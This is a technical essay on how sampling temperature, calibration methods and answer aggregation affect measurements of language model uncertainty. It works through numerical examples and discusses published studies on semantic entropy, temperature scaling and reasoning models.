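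Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA at four temperatures. They compared semantic entropy and other existing uncertainty measures with their own, which is based on rewording each question and checking whether similar wordings lead to similar responses. Besides AUROC, they report PRR, which measures how much the remaining answers improve when the least certain are rejected, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. They fitted the uncertainty values to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing the Brier score.

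| Temperature | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, PRR | Semantic entropy, Brier | Inv-Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.787 | 0.166 | 0.870 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.803 | 0.150 | 0.795 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.827 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.811 | 0.156 | 0.810 |

For semantic entropy, the best temperature is 1.4 by AUROC and 1.0 by the other two scores. For Inv-Entropy, it is 0.3 by AUROC. The standard deviations are around 0.05, so the difference between 0.700 and 0.732 could be chance, though the difference between 0.579 and 0.732 is less likely to be. In a companion table, semantic entropy does best at 1.4 by all three scores. The paper's text identifies that table's data as the science questions of SciQ, but the caption names TriviaQA.

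Temperature also affects which method appears best, and by how much. Inv-Entropy leads semantic entropy by 0.29 at a temperature of 0.3 but by only 0.08 at 1.4. In the paper's main comparison, the TriviaQA AUROC figures for semantic entropy and the other existing methods match those for 0.3, where semantic entropy did worst.

Lau and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images. Most of the existing measures they tested did best at around 1. They used a different model, a different kind of question and up to 50 samples per question, so their result is compatible with the preference for 1.4 on SciQ.

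*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) found that the best temperature depends on both the model and the questions. The study tested four open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on four question sets, with five responses per question and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. With semantic entropy as the measure, Falcon-40B did best at 0.6 on TriviaQA and at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

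They avoid choosing a single temperature by drawing the five responses at five different ones (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0) and feeding them all into the usual formula. They compare the result with that of the best fixed temperature for each model and question set, which they found by looking at the test answers. The mixed temperatures fell short of the best fixed temperature by 3.77% on average, compared with 5.34% for a single temperature that had done well on other models and question sets, and 5.85% for a randomly chosen one. The mixture beat the temperature taken from other models and question sets in 63% of comparisons, so the improvement is modest and not dependable in any single case.

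Mixing temperatures spares the user a search for a good setting, but it does not recover the network's distribution. It measures an average of five distributions, four of them sharpened because their temperatures are below 1, while the fifth is at 1. In the running example, the expected share of A over the five draws is therefore 0.78, about the same as at a fixed temperature of 0.5. Cecere and colleagues tried nothing above 1.0, so their results can't rule out that a higher setting would have done better still.

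Like temperature and truncation, contrastive search changes how a model's text comes out. It penalises candidate tokens that are too similar to the text so far, in order to avoid repetition. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, report that it gave better uncertainty estimates on average for a range of models trained on human preferences, but that the benefits were less consistent for models only fine-tuned on example answers. The penalty is an outside factor in Keeling and Street's sense, because it makes the choice of token depend on something besides the next-token probabilities, but it still helped with prediction.

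### Predicting errors and reporting the distribution

A sampling setting is faithful to a network if, over many draws, each response appears as often as the network's probabilities imply. Unmodified sampling is faithful in this sense for any model. A different setting can still produce scores that better predict errors, even when the network's probabilities contain all the useful information.

A small sample is one reason to raise the temperature when measuring a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.999 on one question and 0.99 on another, with one alternative on each. At temperature 1, five draws will contain a disagreement 0.5% of the time on the first question and 5% on the second, so the model will usually look certain on both. At temperature 2, the leading answers fall to 0.97 and 0.91, and the chances of a disagreement rise to 14% and 38%.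 The higher temperature exaggerates the uncertainty on both questions but makes the difference between them easier to see in five draws. An analyst who could read the probabilities directly would not need to raise the temperature.

This would help explain why semantic entropy can do better above temperature 1, and it suggests the advantage should shrink as the number of samples grows. None of these studies shows that a temperature of 1.4 is closer to what the model computed.

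Many studies use two temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty from samples at temperature 1 but graded a separate answer drawn at 0.1. Cecere and colleagues also drew the graded answer at 0.1, and Lau and colleagues drew it at 0.01. In the running example, the sampler returns A with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 and 0.999 at temperature 0.1, so the 0.6 understates how often a user of the low-temperature system would get the same answer again.

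The practice makes sense if the analyst wants to know about the network rather than the deployed system. Suppose that at temperature 1, answer A has probability 0.6 and the runner-up has 0.3. At temperature 0.1, ten samples would all be A 99% of the time, so the question would look almost as settled as one where A had probability 0.99 at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 1 preserves the difference between the two questions. That difference often predicts mistakes in answers drawn at another temperature, and when it does, it must reflect something about how the network handles the question.

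Song and colleagues instead propose a test that rewards uncertainty measures for rising with temperature. Their Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty is the share of questions on which a measure rises every time the temperature does. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and on TriviaQA over all four temperatures Inv-Entropy scores 19% and semantic entropy 4%. But the user chooses the temperature, and that choice does not change the network's probabilities at temperature 1. A measure that corrected for the temperature and always recovered those probabilities would score 0. Any correct measure would also score 0 on the tied question, where the entropy is 0.69 at every temperature. A high score shows that a measure is sensitive to the sampling temperature, which is useful to know but is not evidence that it measures the model's uncertainty.

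Labels such as "certain" also depend on temperature. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort wrong answers by whether the model had the right information and whether it was certain, using a threshold on a certainty score to decide whether it was certain. If the threshold were 0.7 and the score were the leading answer's share, A would count as uncertain at temperature 1 and certain at 0.5, with no change in the model.

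Their main finding also shows that even a faithful setting has limits. Working with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they looked for questions that a model answers correctly and consistently when asked directly. They then put the same questions in other prompts and found cases, in both base and instruction-tuned models, where the model gave a wrong answer with high certainty. Sampling at temperature 1 would accurately reflect the high probability of the wrong answer, but it would give no sign that the answer was wrong. Choosing temperature 1 also leaves open which prompt to use.

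### What a user of a commercial model can recover

Someone who runs an open model can read the logits and calculate the next-token distribution at any temperature. With a company's service, whether users can do this depends on what the company returns and which settings it lets them change, and both can vary by model.

If the service returns only text but states its temperature, a user can partly undo the effect for one-token answers by raising the observed shares to the power *T* and rescaling them. At *T* = 0.5, the shares 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 for answers A, B and C become 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This works on exact shares but poorly on small samples, since ten draws at *T* = 0.5 miss C about 80% of the time. It can't undo truncation that removes C, because C's share is then 0, and 0 raised to the power *T* is still 0. For longer responses, the user would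 have to make the correction at every step.

If a service hides its temperature, users can't infer it from the text. A network that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and runs at *T* = 0.5 produces one-token answers in the same proportions as a network that gives them 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and runs at *T* = 1, so no number of samples of that question will distinguish the two. This is the strongest case for the view that sampling dispersion is a product of the procedure, because the user can't tell how much of the observed spread comes from the network and how much from the setting.

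Missing probabilities also limit which measures can be used. Cecere and colleagues accessed one of their four models, a LLaMA model, through a service that returned text without probabilities. For that model they report discrete semantic entropy and the number of distinct meanings, which can be computed from counts alone, but not the versions of entropy that use token probabilities.

Lau and colleagues worked around the problem by using a smaller open model as a stand-in. They collected responses from commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and passed them through the stand-in to obtain the numerical representation of meaning and the probability that their measure requires for each response. They also treated an open model as if it were closed, so that they could compare the stand-in's figures with the real ones. With various stand-ins, the measure had an AUROC of 0.840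 to 0.875, against 0.876 with the model's own probabilities. When the stand-in differed greatly from the target, the scores were much less reliable as estimates of how often the model would be wrong, though a small set of labelled answers largely corrected this. Lau and colleagues attribute the steady AUROC to the part of the measure that reflects how widely the responses differ in meaning, which changed little across stand-ins. The stand-in's probabilities were the weaker part, because they also reflect how far the stand-in differs from the target.

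## How choosing a temperature compares with recalibrating afterwards

Temperature scaling recalibrates a classifier after training by dividing its logits by a single number fitted to labelled examples. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method popular with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that accurate modern networks were often overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer design was well calibrated. The paper compared several corrections, and temperature scaling was often the best.

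### Fitting a temperature to labelled answers

The engineer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, runs the network to get its logits, and looks for the temperature with the lowest average log loss:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer and *p*<sub>T</sub> is the softmax probability at temperature *T*.

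Suppose an engineer grades the network's answers to many questions on which it gives its first, second and third choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as it did for A, B and C. The first choice is correct on 45% of them, the second on 34% and the third on 21%. The average loss is 1.12 at *T* = 1, falls to a minimum of 1.05 at about 2.4 and rises to 1.06 at 4. The fitted temperature is therefore about 2.4, which changes the three probabilities to 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21.

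Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss has a single lowest point as long as the network's top choice is wrong on at least one labelled example. At that point, the loss equals the average entropy of the rescaled distributions, which is the loss the network would have if its probabilities were accurate. In the example, the entropy at *T* = 1 is 0.90 and the loss is 1.12, so the network is overconfident. At *T* = 2.4, both are about 1.05. If the network gets every labelled example right, as it might with twenty easy questions, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches 0, and the fit makes the network completely certain even though it could still get harder questions wrong.

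Dividing the logits by 2.4 is what a sampler does when a user sets the temperature to 2.4, but the number is chosen differently. For a base model, the training loss gives a reason to use 1. A researcher who samples at 0.7 because earlier papers did is following a convention. The 2.4 was fitted using knowledge of which answers were correct. If the first choice had been correct on 78% of the questions, the second on 20% and the third on 2%, the same logits would have led to a fitted temperature of 0.5, so nobody could have worked out either value from the network alone.

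Mattei and Loureiro point out that the need to recalibrate seems paradoxical, because training usually minimises the same log loss and so should already have found the right scale. They give the usual explanation, overfitting, but caution that the theory is more complicated for very large networks. A network with millions of weights can fit its training examples too closely, which a single number can hardly do. Guo and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier, whose error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its log loss on them got worse. Language models can also be miscalibrated about answers because they are first trained to predict the next token of a text, not to judge whether an answer is true, and because reward training often disturbs whatever calibration they had.

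### Correcting the number and leaving the answers alone

Other methods adjust only the final confidence value. Histogram binning sorts past answers into bands by confidence and replaces every value in a band with the share of that band's answers that were correct. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve instead, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

None of these methods affects the sampler. In the example, A still comes up in 60% of draws, and the figure shown beside it is 45%. A fitted temperature also leaves the sampler unchanged if the engineer uses it only to calculate the figure. But also setting the sampler to 2.4 makes the answers worse. On the marked questions, draws are correct 39% of the time at temperature 1 and 36% at 2.4, while always giving the top answer is correct 45% of the time. The common claim that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged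 applies to a system that always gives its top answer.

Changing the temperature can change which of two questions the model appears more certain about, as the tied question showed, so a temperature fitted for calibration can also raise or lower the AUROC. Recalibrating afterwards with a strictly increasing function of the final confidence score does not change the AUROC.

### What one temperature can repair

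In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters and were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In a quick additional experiment, they tested versions trained with rewards to be helpful and harmless. These looked badly overconfident, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

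One temperature worked for all three evaluations, as one would expect if reward training had mostly multiplied the logits by a constant. If training had damaged the model's confidence differently on each kind of question, each evaluation would have needed its own correction. Multiplying the logits of A, B and C by 2.5 changes their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and dividing the new logits by 2.5 restores the original values. Kadavath and colleagues don't explain in their account of the experiment how they chose 2.5, but judging whether it worked requires knowing which answers were correct. They warn that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

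Mattei and Loureiro show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Temperature therefore changes the amount of uncertainty while altering the distribution as little as possible. It also keeps the answers in the same order of probability. More flexible methods compute each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, so they could move C ahead of A if the labels favoured C. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes the top answer.

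These guarantees apply to a single choice among fixed options. Mattei and Loureiro show that the guarantees can fail for responses of many tokens, as happened in the earlier example of X*a*, X*b* and Y*c*.

Keeping the order is a drawback when the order is wrong. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared temperature with fine-tuning on a task where the target distribution is known exactly. They asked models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean, and repeated each request 1,000 times. Calibration here means that the numbers come out in the requested proportions, and doesn't concern whether an answer is true.

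They fine-tuned twelve open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights on 24 families of distributions. One version was trained on the exact target probabilities for each next token, and the other on numbers drawn from the target. The test used 36 prompts, covering 12 other families with three settings each. They sampled the fine-tuned models at temperature 1 and the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5.

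The main error measure is the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target, as a fraction of the target's width. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the error was 0.246 at temperature 1 and 0.209 at temperature 3. The two fine-tuned versions had errors of 0.097 and 0.116. Raising the temperature also made more of the output invalid. At temperature 3, no model produced a valid number more than 30% of the time, and at 5 almost no output was valid.

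Baldelli and colleagues then gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results and ignoring how many outputs were invalid. It still did worse than both fine-tuned versions on all but the two smallest of the twelve models. On one of these, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, temperature beat both versions, but at most 9.5% of the model's outputs were valid at any setting, so the estimate rests on few samples.

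Changing the temperature fails in the running example, where a user asks for A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. No temperature can put C ahead of A, and the best available result is close to equal shares. In a real vocabulary, flattening the distribution also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense as an answer. Suppose 10,000 such tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1. Their share rises to 14% at 1.5, 66% at 2 and 96% at 3. Validity followed a similar pattern for most models in the experiment, staying flat up to 1.5 and then collapsing.

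Fine-tuning can change the order, but it can also affect the model's other abilities. On a 100-question sample of school arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62% correct to 2% after training on exact probabilities, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 86% to 90%. This is consistent with what Kadavath and colleagues found, because their model's probabilities seem to have had roughly the right shape at the wrong scale, whereas these models' distributions had the wrong shape.

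### How much outside information each procedure adds

The procedures can be put in order by what they use besides the network and the prompt.

| Procedure | What it adds | Probability reported for A |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the logits | Nothing except the training temperature | 0.60 |
| Unmodified sampling | Random numbers and a sample size | Near 0.60, with a standard error of 0.15 for ten draws |
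| Sampling at a setting chosen for its validation score | Enough labelled answers to compare a few settings | 0.78, if *T* = 0.5 scores best |
| A map fitted to labels | Labelled answers that determine the reported value | 0.45 |

The last two rows differ only in how much information the labels contribute. When Song and colleagues compared four temperatures, the labels could contribute at most two bits, enough to pick one of the four. Fitting a temperature uses the labels to set one number, as precisely as they allow. Histogram binning with ten bands sets ten numbers, and fitting a full matrix of weights for four-option questions sets twenty. Guo and colleagues note that engineers can use the same labelled set to choose settings and to fit the correction.

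Under one proposal, a procedure is external if it uses facts about correctness that the network was not given. This separates the first two rows from the last two. Unmodified sampling is not external by this criterion, even though it gives a different estimate each time, because random numbers contain no information about which answer is right.

But the line doesn't separate accurate reports of the network's distribution from inaccurate ones. Someone who samples at a temperature of 0.5 out of habit uses no labels, yet reports 0.78 for an answer to which the network gives 0.6. An analyst, by contrast, might try several temperatures on labelled questions and find that 1 works best, as Lau and colleagues roughly did for most of the measures they tested. That analyst has used labels but leaves the network's distribution unchanged.

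A method that recalibrates without labels is harder to classify. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that base models are usually better calibrated than the chat models made from them. They run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They leave out questions on which the models choose different answers, because the base model's confidence is then about a different answer, and including those questions makes the temperature too high.

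Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a method based on the base model's confidence reduced this error from 23.7% to 8.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 chat model. A temperature fitted to labels reduced it to 9.7%, but that method was at a disadvantage because the labelled sets for each subject were small. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that another method based on the base model's confidence matched label-fitted temperature scaling on TriviaQA and MMLU.

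Under the proposed line, this correction is not external, because nobody supplied the right answers to any of the questions. However, researchers know only from checking against labels elsewhere that base models tend to be calibrated. The choice of method therefore depends on facts about correctness, even though the calculation uses no labels. The correction can also come from an unrelated network. Luo and colleagues used a Gemma base model to correct OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions, which reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. It would be odd to call that temperature GPT-4o's own just because finding it required no labels. A better line would count any information from outside the network as external, whether it comes from labels, another model or a convention.

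Even then, the phrase "that the network was not given" is hard to apply, because developers give a network a great deal of information about good answers during training. A thousand marked answers count as part of what made the network if developers use them in the last week of training, but as outside information if they use them a week later to fit a temperature.

### Moving the correction into the weights

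A fitted temperature can be built into a network's weights. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as an extra linear layer with weight 1/*T*, added to a network whose other weights are frozen. The network's last layer multiplies by a matrix, so an engineer can divide every entry of that matrix by the fitted temperature, 2.4, and remove the extra layer. Some models also use this matrix to read tokens in, and there the engineer would rescale the layer before the last one instead. At temperature 1, the edited network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21. Apart from rounding, it matches the original network run at temperature 2.4 on every prompt.

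A single temperature can be built into a model's weights by rescaling one matrix, and it is then hard to say whether the correction belongs to the model. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, and rescaling one matrix can't reproduce them all. Truncation can't be built in this way either, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above 0.

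Someone who thinks that a model's confidence is whatever its weights encode will say that the edited model's confidence in A is now 0.45. Keeling and Street worried that users set temperature from outside the model, but the 2.4 is now part of the weights. The two systems would also respond differently to further training. If the original was a base model, more training on text at temperature 1 would tend to return the edited matrix to its old scale, whereas a division by 2.4 in separate code would stay until someone removed it. The drawback of this view is that two systems with identical outputs have different confidence in A, 0.6 in one and 0.45 in the other, because of an edit that added no information to the network.

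If only the input text and the output probabilities matter, the edit changes nothing. Herbold and Lemmerich's position, that a new temperature in effect gives a new language model, leads to this view. On this view, the original network and its division by 2.4 already formed one model with a confidence of 0.45, and the engineer only rearranged its parts. But by the same reasoning, a user who sets the temperature to 0.5 has made a new model, whose own probability for A is 0.78. No temperature could then distort a model's confidence, because the resulting probabilities would always be the new model's own.

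A defender of the dividing line can answer that the 2.4 came from labels, and that putting it in a matrix doesn't change that. This makes the correction permanently external, but by the same reasoning much of a chat model is external too, since reward training also puts people's judgements about answers into the weights. The defender could reply that 2.4 is the same for every question and contains nothing about any particular one, whereas the fine-tuning by Baldelli and colleagues changed how models handled families of distributions they had not trained on. That difference is real, but relying on it has the awkward consequence that a correction can become the model's own if it adds a lot of information, but not if it adds as little as the 2.4 does.

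Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies which network is meant. For the original network, 0.45 is a correction based on outside knowledge, and its logits still give 0.6 at the temperature used in training. The edited network's logits give 0.45 directly, so unmodified sampling recovers it without further use of labels, because someone already used the marked answers to make that network. An analyst who has only the edited weights can't tell from A's 0.45 whether training on text, training with rewards or a division by 2.4 set the scale of the logits.

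## From tokens to answers: a distribution no single pass computes

A, B and C are one token long, so a single pass of the network gives their probabilities. Most real answers take several tokens, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. To get the probability of one of these answers, an analyst has to combine the results of many passes.

### The probability of an answer

The chain rule gives the probability of a complete response. For a prompt *x* and a response *s* with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

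$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Each factor comes from one pass of the network. The last token is a marker that ends the response, so "Paris" and "Paris, of course" count as separate responses. The probability of an answer *a* is the sum over every response that expresses it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s:\,B(s)=a} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *B* is a rule that assigns each response to an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues define the answer distribution in this way.

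Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and starts its response with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It" (0.3) or "Rome" (0.2). It stops after "Paris" or "Rome". If it starts with "It", it always writes "is" next, then "Paris" (0.8) or "Rome" (0.2). The response "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It is Paris" has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the total probability of the answer Paris is 0.74. The first pass gives the token "Paris" 0.5 and the pass after "It is" gives it 0.8, but no pass gives 0.74.

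The rule *B* needs a judge to decide which responses express the same answer, and for free text the judge is often a second model. Its mistakes change the answer distribution even though the first model's probabilities stay the same. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details. The judge treated these as different answers because "Canberra" alone doesn't imply the details, and the entropy was close to its maximum. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) notes that a judge can also be inconsistent, matching one response to a second and the second to a third but not the first to the third. Herbold and Lemmerich treat interpretation as a random process that follows the prompt and the response and adds its own uncertainty.

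### Computed and implied probabilities

The sum over responses has far too many terms to calculate. With a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens, the size Herbold and Lemmerich give for an OpenAI tokeniser, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens and 10⁵³ strings of ten. The network explicitly computes the next-token distribution on every pass, but the answer distribution normally isn't computed explicitly anywhere.

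The distribution over answers is still a definite quantity. In snakes and ladders, the board and the die together fix the probability that a player finishes within 30 turns, although that probability isn't printed on the board. Players can estimate it by playing many games, and it changes if they use a different die. Similarly, the network supplies the probabilities at each step, and the sampling loop turns them into a distribution over answers. With the same network, Paris has a probability of 0.74 under unmodified sampling and 0.88 at temperature 0.5.

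"Readout" suggests copying a value the machine already holds, which describes the 0.5 for the first token well, but not the 0.74. Repeated sampling is better described as measuring a consequence of the network's probabilities. The 0.74 still isn't arbitrary, because specifying the prompt, the sampling loop and the judge fixes its value. Similarly, a chemist can measure a definite half-life even though no atom contains a record of it.

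However, a value can't influence the network's calculations until it has been computed. If the 0.74 exists only as a sum over possible responses, it can't be what leads the model to write "probably Paris". The network would need some internal estimate of it, and whether it has one is a separate empirical question.

### Filters on a tree of responses

Herbold and Lemmerich's tree helps separate the analyst's choices from what the network supplies. Each complete response is a path through the tree, and the branches carry the next-token probabilities. Since no one can visit every path, Herbold and Lemmerich describe each estimation method as a filter that assigns every path a whole number, which is how many times to count it.

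A top-k filter counts a path once if each of its tokens is among the *k* most likely at that step, and otherwise ignores it. For *k* = 2, this leaves 1,024 paths of ten tokens, though the analyst doesn't know in advance how much of the total probability they hold. A probability-mass filter keeps the tokens that top-p would keep. Repeated sampling is also a filter, and it counts each path as many times as the sampler draws it.

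A filter doesn't change the probabilities on the branches. Truncation is a filter when an analyst uses top-k to explore the tree of an untruncated model, but a sampler that truncates during generation produces responses from a different tree. Herbold and Lemmerich note that researchers know little about how truncation in generation and truncation in estimation interact. Temperature changes the probabilities, so it can't be a filter.

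Their printed formula for combining a filter with the tree counts probability twice when the filter is repeated sampling. It multiplies the number of times the sampler drew a path by that path's probability, although likely paths already turn up more often. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ten samples give six As, three Bs and one C, the formula returns 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same distortion as sampling at temperature 0.5. Using only the counts, or only the probabilities of the distinct responses, avoids this.

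The tree also shows why one response reveals little about the total spread, even to someone who can see all the probabilities along it. Herbold and Lemmerich imagine a prompt after which "foo" and "bar" are equally likely, and note that the entropy along a response starting with "foo" ignores everything that could have followed "bar". Suppose "foo" has one possible continuation and "bar" has eight equally likely ones. The entropies at each step add up to 0.69 nats along the "foo" path and 2.77 along any "bar" path. The entropy of the full distribution over responses is 1.73 nats, the average of the two.

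### What a network encodes before it answers

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked for information about dispersion in a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to the logits. They sampled ten responses per question, labelled each question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from one hidden state. On short answers from four models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, probes using a hidden state from the end of a greedy response had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, did only slightly worse. The probes may partly be recognising types of question. Kossen and colleagues suspect this on BioASQ, where many questions ask for yes or no and so allow few different answers. Another result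 is harder to explain by question type. When they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no questions with passages.

Predicting whether entropy is high or low is much easier than predicting the distribution itself. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the harder task by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Given only a school arithmetic problem, the adapted model had to output the distribution of final answers, right or wrong, that the original would produce. Some models came much closer than others. The task is especially hard when the original model reasons in writing, because the adapted model has to predict the result without that reasoning. Even when the training works,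 it shows only that the distribution is easy to learn from what the network computes, not that the original network was already computing it.

A model could also describe its answer distribution in words. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 16 open chat models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question, and compared each summary with 50 responses sampled from the same model. To score a summary, they hid a word in a fresh response and had a second model predict it, once from the summary and once from the 50 responses. A summary scored better when the two predictions were closer.

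Summaries a model wrote directly, with or without step-by-step reasoning, didn't reliably score better than its greedy answer. Summaries it wrote after seeing 20 of its own samples scored better on average than the greedy answer for 15 of the 16 models and tied for the other. Four models trained to reason did no better at describing their distributions directly. For QwQ-32B, the average error was 0.096 for the greedy answer, 0.105 for the direct summary and 0.090 for the summary based on 20 samples.

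Kirchhof and colleagues found that on 36% of questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's summary after step-by-step reasoning offered several possible answers even though its samples all gave one. That the model could list alternatives didn't mean it was likely to give them. For these models, sampling showed the answer distribution more accurately than asking them to describe it.

### Reasoning models

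Computed and implied probabilities differ most in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether a post breaks a rule. In 60% of chains the reasoning concludes that it does, and the final token is then "yes" with probability 0.99. In the other 40% the reasoning concludes the opposite, and "yes" has probability 0.01. For a question *q*, a chain of reasoning *r* and an answer *y*, the overall probability is

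$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(y \mid r, q)$$

The overall probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but the last pass of any one run gives "yes" a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01.

The 0.99 is correct as the probability of "yes" given that particular chain of reasoning, and it mostly reflects whether the model repeats a conclusion it has already written. The 0.60 is the probability given only the question. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two by defining a running probability. After each token, it is the chance that the finished response will give the answer that was most likely at the start. For Paris it begins at 0.74 and moves to 1 if the first token is "Paris", 0.8 if it is "It" and 0 if it is "Rome". The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each token, is still 0.74. A running probability can therefore start at 0.60 and end near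 1 without any inconsistency.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in models that Meta trained with rewards to judge whether content breaks a policy. The probabilities of the final label clustered near 0 and 1 because the verdict had usually appeared in the reasoning already. This mattered in practice because a moderation system needs graded scores to decide which posts to flag.

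They therefore ran the model several times on each post and averaged the label probabilities, which moved some extreme scores towards the middle. They measured the benefit by recall at 90% precision, the share of violating posts the system catches when 90% of the posts it flags are real violations. The table gives the gains on one task at temperature 1, compared with a single run at temperature 0.

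| Reasoning runs | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in recall | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that performance levels off after four runs. But a single run, which involves no averaging, already gains 0.03, so averaging adds at most 0.02. The dip at eight runs suggests that a difference this size could be noise. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best, and higher ones produced more malformed output.

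The plateau also doesn't mean that four runs measure the implied probability well. If each run ends near 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities is almost the same as counting verdicts. For a true value of 0.60, the standard error with four runs is then about 0.24. The shift of scores towards the middle is better evidence that averaging recovers the intermediate probabilities, because the formula predicts that shift.

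On another task, a different remedy raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59, a much larger gain. The model gave a first verdict, answered smaller questions, such as whether the post contained a link, and then gave a final verdict. Because this format changes what the model writes before the label, the scores come from a different distribution and aren't better estimates of the original one.

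### Turning ten answers into one number

The same aggregation rules work for short responses and for the final answers of long chains of reasoning. The table applies five of them to ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 between A, B and C, and to ten samples split evenly between two answers. The last column gives the value each rule approaches for A, B and C as the number of samples grows, if their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

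| Rule | Split 6, 3, 1 | Split 5, 5 | Unlimited samples of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct answers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy divided by the log of the sample count | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of samples that give the same answer. Ten samples make 45 pairs. In the first split, 15 pairs are both A and 3 are both B, so pairwise agreement is 18/45, or 0.40. Over many sets of ten, pairwise agreement averages 0.46, which is the chance that two fresh draws agree.

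The even split is more uncertain than the other split when measured by the share of the most common answer, but less uncertain by the other four rules. The model and samples are the same in each case, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rules. An analyst can reasonably want the share of the most common answer, which gives the chance that the next draw will produce that answer, or a measure like entropy or pairwise agreement, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

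With enough samples, the values of the first three rules depend only on the answer distribution, so they summarise it. The number of distinct answers stops at 3 in the example, but with a real model it keeps rising as the sample grows, because the model gives some probability to a vast number of answers.

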